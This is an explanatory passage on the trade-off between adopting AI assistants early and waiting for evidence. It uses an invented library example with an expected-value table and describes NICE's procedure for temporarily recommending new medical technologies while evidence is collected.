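Waiting for more evidence also has a downside. *Early Economic Evaluation Demonstrates That Noncomputerized Tomography Robotic-Assisted Surgery Is Cost-Effective* notes that ten years of follow-up would reduce the risk of buying a bad surgical robot, but would also deprive patients of a good one, and the technology would probably have changed by then. An invented example shows how to weigh the benefit of waiting against the loss. A library could offer its visitors an assistant for a year, with 1,000 uses a month. There is a 60% chance that the average use is worth +0.1 units and a 40% chance that it is worth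 −0.1. A two-month test would show which is true.

| What the library does | Expected value over the year |
|---|---|
| Offers the assistant now and never tests it | +240 |
| Waits two months for the test, then offers it only if it is good | +600 |
| Offers it now, tests it meanwhile, and withdraws it if it is bad | +640 |
| Waits ten months for a longer test, then offers it only if it is good | +120 |

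Testing is worth far more than the choice between starting now and waiting two months. But the ten-month test is worse than no test, because it leaves only two months to use the result. If the company replaced the model during the year, even the short test would lose some value.

The third option is best only if the library can easily reverse the decision. There is a 40% chance that it will have to withdraw the assistant, so waiting is better if withdrawal would mean a loss of more than 100 units (0.4 × 100 = 40, the difference between the two options). That loss includes any harm that continues after the withdrawal. The case for testing first is therefore stronger when the possible harm is lasting, as when someone stays at home with a stroke and may never recover, than when a visitor gets a clumsy letter and can write another.

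Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, has a formal procedure for using new technologies while they are still being tested. Since 2022 it has temporarily recommended some new medical technologies, many of them digital, on condition that the company collects specified evidence. By May 2025 it had published 21 of these assessments and recommended 19 for use or research while the evidence was being collected. Lovell and colleagues, who carry out such assessments for NICE, explain that the older approach of waiting for definitive evidence puts the financial risk on the company, while patients lose the benefit if the product turns out to be good. Early adoption moves the risk to patients, because money spent on a poor product can't be spent on other care.

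This arrangement is also a compromise on the burden of proof, since the company may sell its product but must collect evidence to keep the recommendation. It has two weaknesses that would matter for assistants. First, companies usually have three years to collect the evidence, far longer than a model now stays in free ChatGPT, and none had finished by the autumn of 2025. Second, Lovell and colleagues worry that a company faces no clear consequence for collecting poor data, apart from a greater risk of rejection later. They suggest estimating in advance how much a study is likely to improve the decision, taking into account what reversing that decision would cost.

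For fast-changing products, shorter and rougher studies may be more useful. *Health economic evaluation of digital nursing technologies* cites Ohinmaa and colleagues' recommendation to run a series of rapid, less detailed evaluations that give decision makers interim advice. The results of each evaluation may then be available while they still apply.

NICE mostly chooses low-risk products for early recommendations, but Lovell and colleagues warn that a low risk to many patients can add up to as much harm as a high risk to a few. Small harms from an assistant with more than a billion users can add up in the same way. A regulator may therefore have good reason to demand evidence now about an error that does each person very little harm, even if the error gives no individual a reason to stop using the assistant.

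Individuals can also decide separately for each kind of use, which a health service buying a product usually cannot. Someone whose only evidence is a two-year-old study and a company's assurance can let the assistant draft letters today, check what it says about a medicine against the leaflet, and call an ambulance for chest pain without asking the assistant first.
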